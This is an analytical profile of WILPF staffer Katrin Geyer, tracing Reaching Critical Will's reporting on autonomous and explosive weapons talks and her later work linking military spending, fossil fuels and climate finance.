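# Katrin Geyer: Disarmament and Ecological Justice Work at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom

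## Reaching Critical Will and Geyer's route into it

Katrin Geyer is the Ecological Justice Programme Manager of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation founded in 1915. Her job title appears in the author note to Tan and Geyer's *The Double Dividend* (2026), an article on military spending and climate finance. She previously worked in WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will (RCW), and co-wrote reports on weapons negotiations with its director, Ray Acheson.

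### WILPF and its disarmament programme

WILPF began in The Hague on 28 April 1915, nine months into the First World War, by its own account (2025). It now has more than 4,500 members, some in national sections and some on their own, according to its *People* page. An International Congress is the highest decision-making body, and an International Board handles governance. Geyer works for the International Secretariat, which runs the day-to-day programmes and has offices in Geneva and New York, where the UN holds most of its disarmament meetings.

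Acheson said in February 2023 that RCW had three staff, out of about 30 across WILPF. In a fundraising appeal, WILPF asks for €500,000 to keep its Secretariat running in 2027, and points out that the world spends as much on its militaries every six seconds.

Felicity Ruby founded Reaching Critical Will in 1999. According to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Ray Acheson* (2023), campaigners had been attending meetings of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and occasionally the UN General Assembly. They went ad hoc, and the meetings were hard to get into and hard to follow. Ruby's programme set out to help people attend and to write up the proceedings for those who couldn't. The intended readers included government officials as well as activists and students, because small delegations cannot cover every meeting and newly posted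 diplomats may know little about the subject.

In its first years, RCW worked mainly on nuclear weapons. According to WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation*, it began covering the NPT in 2000 and the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in 2002. The programme later took on the arms trade, small arms, autonomous weapons, and explosive weapons in populated areas (the bombing and shelling of towns and cities). Acheson says the attention given to each has risen and fallen, as one would expect of a team that, in Acheson's recollection, has never had more than four people.

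### How the programme works

Staff of Reaching Critical Will (RCW) attend negotiations and record what each delegation argues. According to its *What we do* page, RCW posts statements and documents online in real time, publishes a report with analysis daily or weekly, and archives everything. At some meetings, it also acts as the liaison between the UN and other non-governmental organisations, helping them get access to the conference.

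Other groups share some of the writing. For example, several organisations jointly produce the *First Committee Monitor*, which RCW compiles and edits (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor 2018*, 2018).

Acheson told the Wilson Center that many government officials rely on the archive because the UN's own website is less complete and harder to search. Acheson had also heard that outgoing diplomats send their successors there to find their own country's position from three years earlier, because their office no longer has a copy. This secondhand story is weak evidence of how common the practice is, though it fits the way foreign ministries rotate their staff.

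RCW is an advocate, not a neutral observer. As Acheson puts it, "all of our work that is analysis, is also advocacy." The people taking notes in the room also lobby the delegations they report on. Readers can use the reports with some confidence to find out who argued what, particularly where the archive also holds the original statements. The editorials give the views of a participant that wants the weapons eliminated.

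Acheson's main example of the lobbying is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which sets rules for international arms transfers. When the UN first took the subject up, most governments told RCW they did not see what the arms trade had to do with gender-based violence. About six years later, more than 100 governments had signed statements saying that the treaty must include a binding provision on gender-based violence, and it does. Acheson, who campaigned for the provision, credits RCW, the women's network of the International Action Network on Small Arms and a few other groups. The change in what governments said is on record, but RCW's share in bringing it about is much harder to establish. The earliest dated record of Geyer at WILPF is an event about putting the provision into practice.

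RCW takes no money from nuclear-armed states. Its funding comes from some other governments, foundation grants for particular projects, and small private donations. The interviewer, Michal Onderco, pressed Acheson on how a European NATO country's grant to RCW differs from the same country's grant to a think tank working on test-ban verification. Acheson replied that government donors fund RCW's general work and have no say over the content, and that RCW sometimes criticises them heavily, whereas a project grant can tie the recipient to a donor's political goal. The distinction is fair, but donors can still shape a programme by choosing what to fund, and Acheson says RCW's donors mostly like to fund conference reporting and the archive.

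### Ray Acheson

Acheson, who uses they/them pronouns, came to the subject through an internship with Randall Forsberg, a leader of the American Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s. They joined RCW as an intern in 2005 and were running it by 2007. Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page lists two books by Acheson, *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* and *Abolishing State Violence*, and an affiliation with Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security. From 2008 to 2024 Acheson represented WILPF on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of about 600 organisations that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. ICAN lobbied for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted that year and which entered into force in 2021.

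### The CCW and the consensus rule

Much of RCW's reporting on autonomous weapons comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum with unhelpful rules of procedure. The CCW is a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols, and members can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them. That made it a natural place to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

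The talks started as informal meetings of experts. RCW attended the third meeting, in Geneva in April 2016, to argue for a ban before anyone fielded the weapons, as WILPF (2016) announced beforehand. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, and the CCW's members have to keep renewing its mandate. Varella covered its session of 2 to 6 March 2026 in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Delegations went through a "rolling text", a draft that changes from session to session, with one session left in a three-year mandate.

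CCW members decide by consensus. In practice, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and a single objection blocks the decision. Members need consensus to open treaty negotiations, to set the GGE's mandate and to adopt a session's report, so a government that dislikes where the talks are heading can stop them well before there is a treaty. Delegations therefore tend to write drafts that the most reluctant state might tolerate.

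Consensus also makes it harder to see which state blocked a decision. When the First Committee votes, anyone can look up afterwards how each country voted. There is no such list for a blocked CCW decision, and the official report, which every delegation has to accept, need not name the state that objected. Readers have to work it out from the statements made in the room, which RCW collects. In August 2019, for example, a headline in its *Latest news from RCW* named Russia and the United States as the countries still blocking concrete measures on "killer robots", the campaigners' term for autonomous weapons.

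There is a serious case for requiring consensus. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a ban on autonomous weapons that leaves out the countries building them might change very little. Consensus gives those countries a reason to take part, since even a clear majority can't outvote them. Campaigners answer that it also encourages them to attend in order to block an agreement. In an Amnesty International press release issued after CCW talks ended without agreement, the organization's adviser Verity Coyle called on willing states to start a process outside the convention, as earlier groups of states had done for landmines and cluster munitions. Richard Moyes of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots added that a clear majority of states already saw a need for meaningful human control over the use of force.

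The disagreement is mainly about whether a weapons treaty is worth having without the major military powers. Acheson, RCW's director, calls the nuclear ban treaty a success even though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Acheson points to investors who have pulled out of nuclear weapon producers, city councils in nuclear-armed states that have backed the treaty, and parliamentary debates that had not happened before. Those effects are real, but they fall far short of dismantling warheads. Acheson is betting that norms will shift slowly and governments will then move quickly, but it is uncertain whether that holds for a weapon that armies are only starting to buy.

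WILPF's position goes further than most governments' in the GGE. WILPF states that it wants to prohibit autonomous weapon systems and any military or police use of AI, and that it joined Stop Killer Robots when the campaign began. Geyer wrote about the GGE talks in the *CCW Report*, which WILPF's RCW programme publishes on CCW meetings, and also worked on a 2021 report about explosive weapons in populated areas.

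### Geyer's first dated post

The earliest dated job title found for Geyer is Disarmament Programme Associate, in August 2019. It appears on WILPF's flyer *Women, weapons, and war*, for a lunchtime side event at the fifth conference of the Arms Trade Treaty's member states. The flyer gives the date as Monday 26 August without a year, but a WILPF announcement lists the conference as 26 to 30 August 2019 in Geneva.

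Geyer was the event's "focal point", the person to contact about it, and did not speak on the panel. Allison Pytlak, then the disarmament programme manager, moderated. The four speakers came from WILPF's sections in Colombia, Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Sri Lanka, and the event ran in English, French and Spanish. According to the flyer, WILPF wanted them there because, although the conference's theme was gender-based violence, policymakers and experts had done most of the talking, with little direct input from people who had lived through such violence or worked against it locally. Instead of hearing prepared speeches, the audience was to hear the panel answer agreed questions from Pytlak, such as how different weapons contribute to different forms of violence and why women's participation in disarmament is about more than numbers.

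The conference adopted decisions on gender-based violence on 30 August, according to the same RCW news list. There is little reason to credit the side event for them, since the theme was on the agenda before the panel met. The flyer shows only that by the summer of 2019 Geyer was on the disarmament staff, in a post junior to Pytlak's and Acheson's, and was handling the arrangements for an event on the provision that RCW had spent years lobbying for.

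A search found no source for Geyer's education, earlier jobs or date of joining WILPF, so August 2019 is the earliest confirmed date in Geyer's career, which may have begun earlier. In general remarks on recruitment that did not mention Geyer, Acheson said the programme looks for people who have some experience of disarmament or the United Nations, can apply feminist analysis to government policy, and can write to very tight deadlines, sometimes producing a report every day of a conference.

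It is also unclear when Geyer left disarmament work. In a photo caption from COP27, the UN climate summit of November 2022, WILPF calls Geyer the International Secretariat's Environment Focal Point. A focal-point role can be held alongside another job, so the caption does not show that Geyer had left the disarmament team by then. RCW's current staff page lists only Acheson, Emma Bjertén and Laura Varella.

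## Disarmament work on autonomous and explosive weapons

Geyer wrote or co-wrote two reports from these years, both about explosive weapons in populated areas (EWIPA). The first, by Geyer alone, covers a consultation in Geneva in November 2019. The second, by Jillian Rafferty, Geyer and Acheson, covers online talks in March 2021.

Geyer's part in RCW's writing on autonomous weapons is less clear. Acheson alone signed the *CCW Report* editorials of August 2019, November 2019 and July 2021, and no confirmed byline links Geyer to a particular article in the reports. The case against autonomous weapons below is therefore Acheson's and WILPF's. Geyer worked for the programme that made this case and reported on the explosive weapons talks, where many of the same governments opposed the programme with much the same arguments.

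### The case for a ban

WILPF's objection to autonomous weapons starts with human responsibility. Reaching Critical Will's (RCW) *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems* argues that a human must be legally and morally accountable for taking a life, and that assigning the killing to a machine evades that responsibility. RCW also sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By November 2019, 30 states were calling for a ban, according to RCW's *November E-News*.

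Acheson (2021) makes a longer version of the argument in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence*, an editorial on a week of informal GGE consultations. A machine built to attack people matches its sensor readings against categories that somebody has built from data, and the match determines who gets attacked. Acheson expects this sorting to go wrong, and more often for some groups than for others, given what is already known about algorithmic bias and misidentification. Acheson also objects to the sorting when it works, because the machine reduces a human being to data points and then uses force against that person.

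The objection that autonomous weapons make errors is empirical, and it would weaken if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The objection that they reduce people to data doesn't depend on their accuracy. It will mostly persuade people who already think being killed by an algorithm is worse than being killed by an artillery shell, whose crew may never see whom it hits.

The CCW's own protocol on mines provides a legal precedent for treating attacks on people separately. Article 36, a British campaign group, pointed out during the consultations that the protocol distinguishes antipersonnel mines from other mines, even though the two can work in much the same way. The distinction depends on whether the weapon applies force to a person or to an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots both wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons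 that target people. The ICRC also wanted to ban unpredictable systems, and the Campaign also wanted to ban systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

Acheson called this essential but insufficient, and wanted to prohibit autonomous weapon systems outright. They reasoned that governments could argue endlessly about what counts as autonomy or human control, so it was better to set the limit early. But some systems already use sensors and AI to track and intercept incoming missiles, and Acheson conceded that hardly anyone wanted to discuss banning those. This makes it much harder to win support for an outright ban than for a ban on systems that target people.

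### What governments reply

The United States holds that the law for these weapons already exists. International humanitarian law (IHL), the rules on conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. It also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules apply to any weapon, however it chooses its target. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States delegation told the GGE that much more could be done to reach a common understanding of what existing law requires.

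A second United States statement, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), recommended risk assessments that weigh the technology's benefits against its potential risks and that states can adjust as development continues. On this view, a ban is premature because it would commit states to a decision before anyone knew how the weapons performed.

The main benefit claimed for autonomous weapons is precision, which might mean fewer civilian deaths. In the editorial, Acheson dismisses this as a pretext, arguing that if these governments cared about civilians, they would stop bombing towns and selling arms into war zones. But a government with bad motives could still field a missile that kills fewer bystanders. Acheson's better reply is that autonomous weapons, like armed drones before them, are likely to lower the threshold for using force. If so, total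 deaths could rise even if each strike killed fewer people. Neither side could show much evidence on this in 2021.

France proposed prohibiting "fully" autonomous lethal systems while generally permitting "partially" autonomous ones, with regulation for some. By Acheson's account, the "fully" autonomous category covered little more than weapons that operate without human interaction or that other machines have built. Few armies want a weapon they can't command, so the ban would have required its supporters to give up very little.

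Most of the evidence here on Russia's position comes from its critics. UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* lists Russia, Australia, Israel, South Korea and the United States as opposing any new treaty or political declaration at the GGE's August 2018 session. In 2021, Acheson counted Russia among the states that wanted as few limits as possible. Most of what campaigners wrote about Russia in these years concerned procedure.

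### Consensus as a shield

Acheson (2019) wrote in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* that Russia "single-handedly" cut the GGE's time in 2019 to seven days. The last meeting of that year's session ran until 03:08 and produced a report that Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called disappointing, with an unambitious plan for what came next. In November, the CCW's members gave the group ten days for 2020.

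Because of the pandemic, the GGE met in September 2020 with some delegates in the room and some online. Russia stayed away and afterwards insisted that the meeting had "no official status", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting that November, and members did not agree on a new programme of work until April 2021. This is why the consultations that Acheson wrote about in July 2021 were informal.

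Acheson argues more broadly that consensus protects the countries developing the weapons. The clearest example in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (Acheson, 2019) concerns incendiary weapons. Most delegations that spoke about them at the November 2019 meeting condemned them or expressed concern, but two countries publicly opposed putting the subject back on the agenda, and it stayed off. This supports the argument, although more countries may have been opposed, since a reluctant government can keep quiet while others block the proposal.

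Acheson noted that talks on the bombing and shelling of towns had suffered relatively little. Austria and Ireland had moved them into a separate process, where no single state could stop them. Geyer reported on that process.

### Geyer's report on the first consultation

Austria hosted 133 states at a conference in Vienna on 1 and 2 October 2019. Reaching Critical Will's *States commit to take political action on explosive weapons at Vienna conference* records wide support there for a political declaration, a public commitment that governments endorse but that is not legally binding. Ireland offered to lead the drafting and called a first consultation in Geneva for 18 November.

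Geyer reported on that half-day meeting for RCW. More than 200 people attended, and delegations made 36 interventions. Geyer sorted the interventions under eleven headings, from humanitarian impacts to follow-up meetings, so that readers can look up a subject and see which governments took which side. The International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW), whose steering group includes WILPF, republished the report under Geyer's name.

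Much of the argument was about weapons with "wide area effects". The ICRC said a large explosive yield, inaccurate delivery or several munitions arriving at once can spread damage well past the target. In a joint statement, eight Latin American countries, along with Austria, Senegal, Mozambique and others, called for signatories to commit to avoiding the use of such weapons in populated areas. Israel called appeals of this kind "counterproductive and unreasonable as far as law abiding states are concerned". The United States said a broad policy of avoidance would not help people who have to make complex judgements case by case. Together with Germany and the United Kingdom, it presented a draft paper of practical measures instead.

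Geyer also recorded disagreement over the declaration. The United Kingdom, Egypt, Turkey and Canada did not want it to create new norms. The ICRC answered that the pattern of grave civilian harm raised serious questions about how states interpret existing rules and whether they comply with them. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that works with disabled people and war victims, doubted that a text restating the law would change anything.

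Geyer's own opinions are hard to find in the report. Geyer opens by noting a shared recognition that more needed to be done to protect civilians, then almost entirely reports what states said and where they disagreed. Readers who know RCW from Acheson's editorials may be surprised by how dry it is. Ireland told the meeting that it hoped to adopt the declaration in Dublin in late May 2020.

### The March 2021 report

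The political declaration on explosive weapons took much longer. Ireland held a second consultation in February 2020 and released a draft in March, just as the pandemic stopped the meetings. It then collected written comments, issued a revised draft in January 2021 and held online talks from 3 to 5 March, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Process for a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons*.

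RCW published its report on 12 March, a week after the talks ended. Duke University's publications database lists it as Rafferty, Acheson and Geyer (2021), *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration*. Acheson alone signed the editorial. Rafferty, Geyer and Acheson are credited, in that order, with the much longer "Positions" section, but the report doesn't specify who wrote which part.

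For each theme in the draft, the "Positions" section summarises the split and then lists what individual delegations wanted, often with paragraph numbers and replacement wording. Much of it concerns single words. The earlier draft's title referred to harm "arising from" explosive weapons, while the revised title referred to harm that "can arise" from them. Norway thought the earlier wording was factually correct, since these weapons cause harm often enough, even if not every time. Australia, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred "can". Australia added that the declaration would need the support of key militaries that take part in armed conflict.

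The draft also mentioned the natural environment for the first time. WILPF and several others welcomed this and asked for more. Israel wanted the mention removed because any type of weapon can affect the environment. Geyer later moved to WILPF's environmental work, but the report does not show who drafted this passage.

The tone is less even than in Geyer's 2019 report. The authors call Humanity & Inclusion's arguments on help for victims "clear and compelling", and they write that a few states wanted the text to present current military conduct favourably "despite the catastrophic harm to civilians". They also list WILPF's own proposals in the third person alongside everyone else's. Readers have more reason for caution with the summaries that open each theme than with the lists beneath them.

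### The core commitment

The main fight was over paragraph 3.3. In the January 2021 draft, states would commit their armed forces to policies that avoid civilian harm, including by "restricting" the use of explosive weapons with wide area effects in populated areas when the effects may be expected to extend beyond a military objective. Rafferty, Geyer and Acheson sorted the responses into proposals to strengthen the paragraph and proposals to weaken it. The main ones were:

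| Change sought to paragraph 3.3 | Proposed or supported by |
|---|---|
| "Stop" or "end" the use of these weapons in populated areas | WILPF, INEW, and Palestine (with "avoid" as a fallback) |
| "Avoid" their use | Chile and Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, the ICRC, three UN agencies and others |
| "Minimise" their use | Norway |
| Keep "restrict" but add "in accordance with IHL" | Sweden, Republic of Korea |
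| Refrain only where civilian harm would be excessive | France, Belgium |
| Delete the restriction on use | United States |

The French proposal replaces the test in Ireland's draft through a seemingly modest edit. Under Ireland's draft, a commander would ask whether the effects were likely to reach beyond the target, which is largely a physical question about the weapon and its surroundings. France's wording would have the commander ask instead whether the expected civilian harm was excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is the proportionality rule, which already binds every party to a conflict, so a state that accepted France's version would only be promising to obey existing law.

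France and its allies argued that explosive weapons have many lawful uses, and that any commitment to change behaviour would go beyond existing law. Israel complained that the draft confused two separate legal rules, distinction and proportionality. Belgium said that a reference to avoiding these weapons would "hinder operational planning". At the Vienna conference, France had raised the more practical concern that a policy of avoidance could turn cities into havens for armed groups. A group has a reason to fight from a town if it knows its enemy will not use heavy weapons there.

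On the other side of the debate, INEW argued that civilians die in strikes that the attackers describe as lawful, so better compliance with the law would not be enough to protect them. Chile and Mexico said that a commitment to avoid using the weapons would regulate them without prohibiting them and would create no new legal obligation. Switzerland sought a compromise and read the existing draft as asking states only to limit use to situations where they had taken the necessary precautions.

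The United States claimed during the three days that using these weapons in a town could sometimes be the way to keep civilian deaths and injuries lowest. Acheson responded in an editorial by citing Raqqa in Syria, where the UN found a "staggering loss of civilian life" from the US-led coalition's bombing, and Mosul in Iraq, where US bombing destroyed large parts of the city and displaced nearly two million people. These cases make it hard to believe that bombing usually protects the people underneath it. They don't settle the American claim, however, because the editorial doesn't compare the bombing with what a siege or a street-by-street assault would have done to the same cities.

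Acheson also compared the phrase "not all explosive weapon use" to "not all men", and asked governments to listen to survivors before listening to the states that do the bombing. Acheson wrote those passages, not Geyer or Rafferty.

### The Dublin declaration

The pandemic delayed the next round for another year. By April 2022 Ireland had a second revised draft, and its core commitment now included the phrase "restricting or refraining", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Declaration Expected on Explosive Weapons* (2022). States agreed on a final text in Geneva on 17 June. Varella (2022) wrote the RCW report on that meeting, *States agree to final text of political declaration*, and Geyer's name is not on it.

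Eighty-three states signed the declaration in Dublin on 18 November 2022, three years to the day after the meeting that Geyer covered. According to WILPF's summary, they agreed to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas. They also agreed to share data on the humanitarian consequences of their operations, assist victims and make it easier for aid to reach civilians.

WILPF had called for "stop", and a campaign backed by the ICRC and the UN agencies had called for "avoid", but neither succeeded. The United States tried to delete "restrict", but it stayed in, and the addition of "refrain" allows for not using the weapons at all. France and Belgium, which had tried to tie the commitment to the proportionality rule, were among the states that voiced support for the final text in June or said they would endorse it.

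No government could veto the text, but countries with active militaries could still bargain over the wording by threatening not to join. The declaration's effect now depends on whether armed forces rewrite their own policies.

### The autonomous weapons talks in 2026

The autonomous weapons talks stayed inside the CCW, where the GGE had a mandate to formulate elements of a possible instrument and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 (Varella, *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, 2025). The GGE's final session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a significantly watered-down report and a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). That left the decision to the Review Conference, which the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to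 Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had described in August as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

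## Ecological justice work since 2023

By June 2023, Geyer was WILPF's Environment Advisor, according to its account of a side event on demilitarisation at that month's climate talks in Bonn (WILPF, 2023). WILPF also named her there as the contact for anyone who wanted to help raise the subject at COP28, that year's UN climate summit, and later listed her under the same title in its five-person COP28 delegation. By April 2026, her title was Ecological Justice Programme Manager.

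### When the change happened

A search found no date for when Geyer left the disarmament post. Geyer's last dated disarmament publication is the March 2021 report on explosive weapons. When WILPF launched a webpage on the environment in June 2022, it directed enquiries to a general membership address and named no staff (WILPF, 2022). Five months later, at COP27, Geyer was the Secretariat's Environment Focal Point. Geyer therefore probably changed posts in 2022 or early 2023, though a contact address is weak evidence.

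According to Reaching Critical Will (RCW), Acheson is still its director, Bjertén is its manager, and Varella is its coordinator. Varella previously worked for RCW as a consultant, mainly on explosive weapons.

WILPF had connected militaries with environmental damage long before Geyer's title changed. In 1970, its congress passed a resolution deploring pollution from military activity, according to WILPF's *Peace, Feminism, and the Environment* (2021). The discussion paper lists work on explosive weapons among WILPF's environmental activities, so Geyer was already working on something WILPF considered partly environmental. But the paper doesn't mention Geyer, and there is no sign that Geyer had a separate environmental role before COP27.

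After COP28, Geyer moderated the delegation's online report-back on 20 December, which WILPF (2023) had advertised to the public. Three papers followed in 2024, all cited in *The Double Dividend* (Geyer and Riccoboni, 2026). Geyer wrote one alone, on how a fossil fuel treaty could serve peace, and another with Michelle Benzing, a fellow COP28 delegate, on moving military spending into climate finance. The third, with Acheson, Varella and Genevieve Riccoboni, was on the nuclear and fossil fuel industries and the police. Geyer had left the disarmament staff, or was about to, but was still writing with them.

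### The Fossil Fuel Treaty and the 2025 article

Much of this later work supports the Fossil Fuel Treaty, a proposed international agreement to phase out coal, oil and gas. The treaty would address the supply of fossil fuels, whereas the Paris Agreement addresses emissions. Its members would stop expanding fossil fuel production and wind down existing production. They would also pay for a just transition, which means sharing the costs and benefits of moving away from fossil fuels fairly among workers and countries. After the COP29 summit of 2024 failed to recommit explicitly to moving away from fossil fuels, WILPF urged willing states to go ahead through the treaty. Eighteen states backed the proposal in April 2026, but formal negotiations had not begun.

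In *9 Ways Fossil Fuels Are Tied to Conflict*, Tan and Geyer (2025) argue that such a treaty would also reduce war. Mitzi Jonelle Tan is a climate activist from the Philippines who organises for the treaty campaign.

The strongest of Tan and Geyer's nine links is money. Russia has earned more than €937 billion from fossil fuels since 2022. Tan and Geyer also cite an estimate by the campaign group Global Witness that the Russian government collected €1.1 billion in direct taxes on crude oil sold to the European Union in 2023, enough to buy more than 1,200 Kalibr cruise missiles. A government that depends on oil revenue would find it harder to fight a long war without it, though nobody can trace a particular barrel to a particular missile.

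It's less clear that the treaty would reduce that revenue. If its members produced less oil while Russia stayed outside, the price could rise and Russia could earn more per barrel. Falling demand would reduce Russia's revenue more reliably. Tan and Geyer don't discuss this difference between cutting supply and cutting demand.

Their point that armed forces depend on oil is also strong, because jets, warships and tanks have no ready substitute for it and governments keep them in use for decades. Geyer and Riccoboni later added that F-35 fighters are expected to be flying well after 2050.

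A third link is the estimate that a quarter to a half of all wars between states since 1973 have had some connection with oil. It comes from a 2013 article by Jeff Colgan in *International Security* on the "pathways from oil to war". The connection can be much looser than a war fought to seize an oil field, so the estimate doesn't show how many of these wars would have been avoided if the world had used less oil.

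### The Double Dividend

WILPF and the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative published Geyer and Riccoboni's paper in late April 2026. Tan and Geyer launched it with an article of the same main title. Its release coincided with the first international conference on moving away from fossil fuels, which Colombia and the Netherlands hosted in Santa Marta, Colombia. WILPF has since cited the paper in a submission to the UN climate body.

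The two dividends are money for the transition and better relations between states. Geyer and Riccoboni argue that enough money exists for climate finance but that it is not treated as a priority. Governments spent US$2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2024. An expert group on climate finance has estimated that developing countries need US$1 trillion a year in outside funding for climate action, while governments at COP29 agreed on a goal of at least US$300 billion a year by 2035. The group also estimated that spending on just transition in developing countries must rise from about US$10 billion a year to US$50 billion by 2035. Only about one per cent of the money on offer for the energy transition comes as grants, and most of the rest is lent at market interest rates, which puts recipient countries further into debt.

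The totals show that governments can find very large sums when they want to, but not that a smaller military budget would turn into climate finance. Geyer and Riccoboni cite economists who expect governments to borrow to pay for rearmament, and a government willing to borrow for tanks may not be willing to borrow for solar farms abroad. The United Kingdom is a better example for them because, as Geyer points out in the April article with Tan, its government openly announced in 2025 that it would cut development and climate spending to help fund a military increase.

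### Where the figures come from

The spending total comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which recorded a tenth consecutive annual rise in 2024 and growth of 37 per cent since 2015. Tan and Geyer give a newer total of US$2.88 trillion for 2025. SIPRI (2025) also published a policy paper on how states and civil society could help reverse the rise. The UN Secretary-General warned in a 2025 report that spending could reach US$4.7 to 6.6 trillion by 2035 if current trends continue.

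The emissions figures are much less reliable, because states don't have to report their militaries' emissions to the UN. The best-known estimate is that militaries cause at least 5.5 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Geyer and Riccoboni attribute it to Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, citing a 2022 report by Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell. That report is also the source of the claim that the world's armed forces would be the fourth-largest emitter if they were a country.

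The paper also includes an estimate that the 20 biggest military spenders caused at least 10 billion tonnes of emissions in the first quarter of this century. The estimate comes from Tipping Point North South, a campaign group whose staff also commented on a draft of the paper. The group inferred the emissions from the US$40 trillion these states spent.

The two estimates fit badly together. Geyer and Riccoboni equate 10 billion tonnes with roughly a quarter of the world's annual emissions, which puts a full year at about 40 billion. The arithmetic is then:

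- 5.5 per cent of 40 billion tonnes is 2.2 billion tonnes a year.
- 10 billion tonnes over 25 years is 0.4 billion tonnes a year, or one per cent of the world total.

The top 20 countries account for more than 80 per cent of military spending, so leaving out the others explains little of the gap between the two estimates. The lower figure is given as a minimum, which may explain more of it. But a fivefold difference is large, and the fourth-place ranking depends on the higher estimate.

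There is better evidence that military spending raises emissions. In *The Green Peace Dividend*, Markó (2024) used sudden changes in military spending to estimate its effect, and found that a one-percentage-point rise in the military's share of the economy increases total emissions by 1 to 1.5 per cent. That share rose from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent worldwide between 2022 and 2024. On Markó's estimate, a rise of that size would add a modest amount to emissions, roughly 0.3 to 0.45 per cent.

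Some figures were stated less precisely in the publicity. Tan and Geyer write that the richest countries spend 30 times as much on their armed forces as on climate finance for vulnerable nations. WILPF (2023) had already used that ratio in a factsheet for COP28, alongside spending data for 2022, so it predates the 2024 and 2025 totals now cited with it. The factsheet applied the ratio to the rich countries expected to provide climate finance under UN rules, a group that excludes China and Russia, but the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's press release applies it to "the largest militaries".

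### The proposed fund

Geyer and Riccoboni propose that the treaty set up a Global Just Transition Fund. The money could come from levies on fossil fuel production and contributions from member states, including an agreed percentage of their annual military spending. They do not specify the percentage. To draw on the fund, a state might have to ratify the treaty, which would commit it to ending fossil fuel expansion, and present plans for phasing out existing production. The fund would help governments manage without the oil or coal revenue they depend on, make clean energy affordable and protect workers.

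A contribution set as a percentage of military spending doesn't require any state to spend less on its military. A state could pay its share and still buy more weapons, and the fund would then receive more. The proposal therefore needs a second commitment, and elsewhere the paper recommends that every country cut its military budget by an agreed amount, such as ten per cent a year.

There is a discouraging precedent from 1973, when the UN General Assembly recommended that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by ten per cent and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States declined to take part, and the committee meant to distribute the money never formally met.

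One per cent of the original budget, or a tenth of a ten per cent cut, is a reasonable figure for a worked example. The table below is arithmetic, not a forecast. It uses the 2024 world total of US$2,718 billion and the paper's figure that the 15 largest spenders account for 80 per cent of it. Because the paper doesn't give the budgets of the 18 states that back the treaty, the last row assumes that none of them is in the top 15 and that their budgets are average for the 178 UN members outside it.

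| Who pays one per cent | Combined military budget | Raised per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | US$2,718 billion | US$27 billion |
| Every state outside the top 15 | US$544 billion | US$5.4 billion |
| 18 average states outside the top 15 | US$55 billion | US$0.55 billion |

Just transition spending in developing countries needs to grow by about US$40 billion a year. One per cent of every state's military budget would cover about two-thirds of that, while one per cent from the 18 states backing the treaty would cover less than a fiftieth. That last figure is probably too high, since many of the treaty's prominent supporters are small island states. Many of the backers would also expect to receive money from the fund. The fund would need rich members to work, and Geyer and Riccoboni call on wealthy countries to commit a share of their military budgets.

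### Security threats and absent powers

One objection to cutting military spending is that governments arm because they feel threatened, sometimes with good reason. Geyer and Riccoboni accept that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was one of the main causes of the recent rise in spending. They also list Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, among the leaders who have raised the issue at climate summits. But Rinkēvičs was complaining that the invasion had forced money out of climate investment and into defence, which is a criticism of Russia rather than of Latvia's defence budget.

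They begin their reply by asking why states can't pay for both. They answer that no state has found such a balance and that current trends make one less and less realistic. They also argue that military spending can make countries less safe because neighbours respond by spending more, and they cite research linking higher spending to deadlier wars and only modest gains in deterrence. Their historical example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev cut Soviet military spending and the United States followed.

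This works best for rivals who might both agree to cut. Gorbachev led one of the two superpowers, but a small country can't count on an aggressive neighbor to match its cuts. The research on deadlier wars can also be read another way, since states that expect a bad war have reason to spend more beforehand. A modest gain in deterrence may also matter a lot to a government that fears invasion. The paper doesn't separately address a country in Ukraine's position.

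The other difficulty is that the largest spenders would probably stay out. Geyer and Riccoboni reply that a treaty doesn't have to be universal to be effective, and point to the agreements on landmines and nuclear weapons. A group of committed states can set a standard that influences banks, local governments and eventually national policy. They also see an advantage in leaving the military powers out at first, because those powers then can't block the text.

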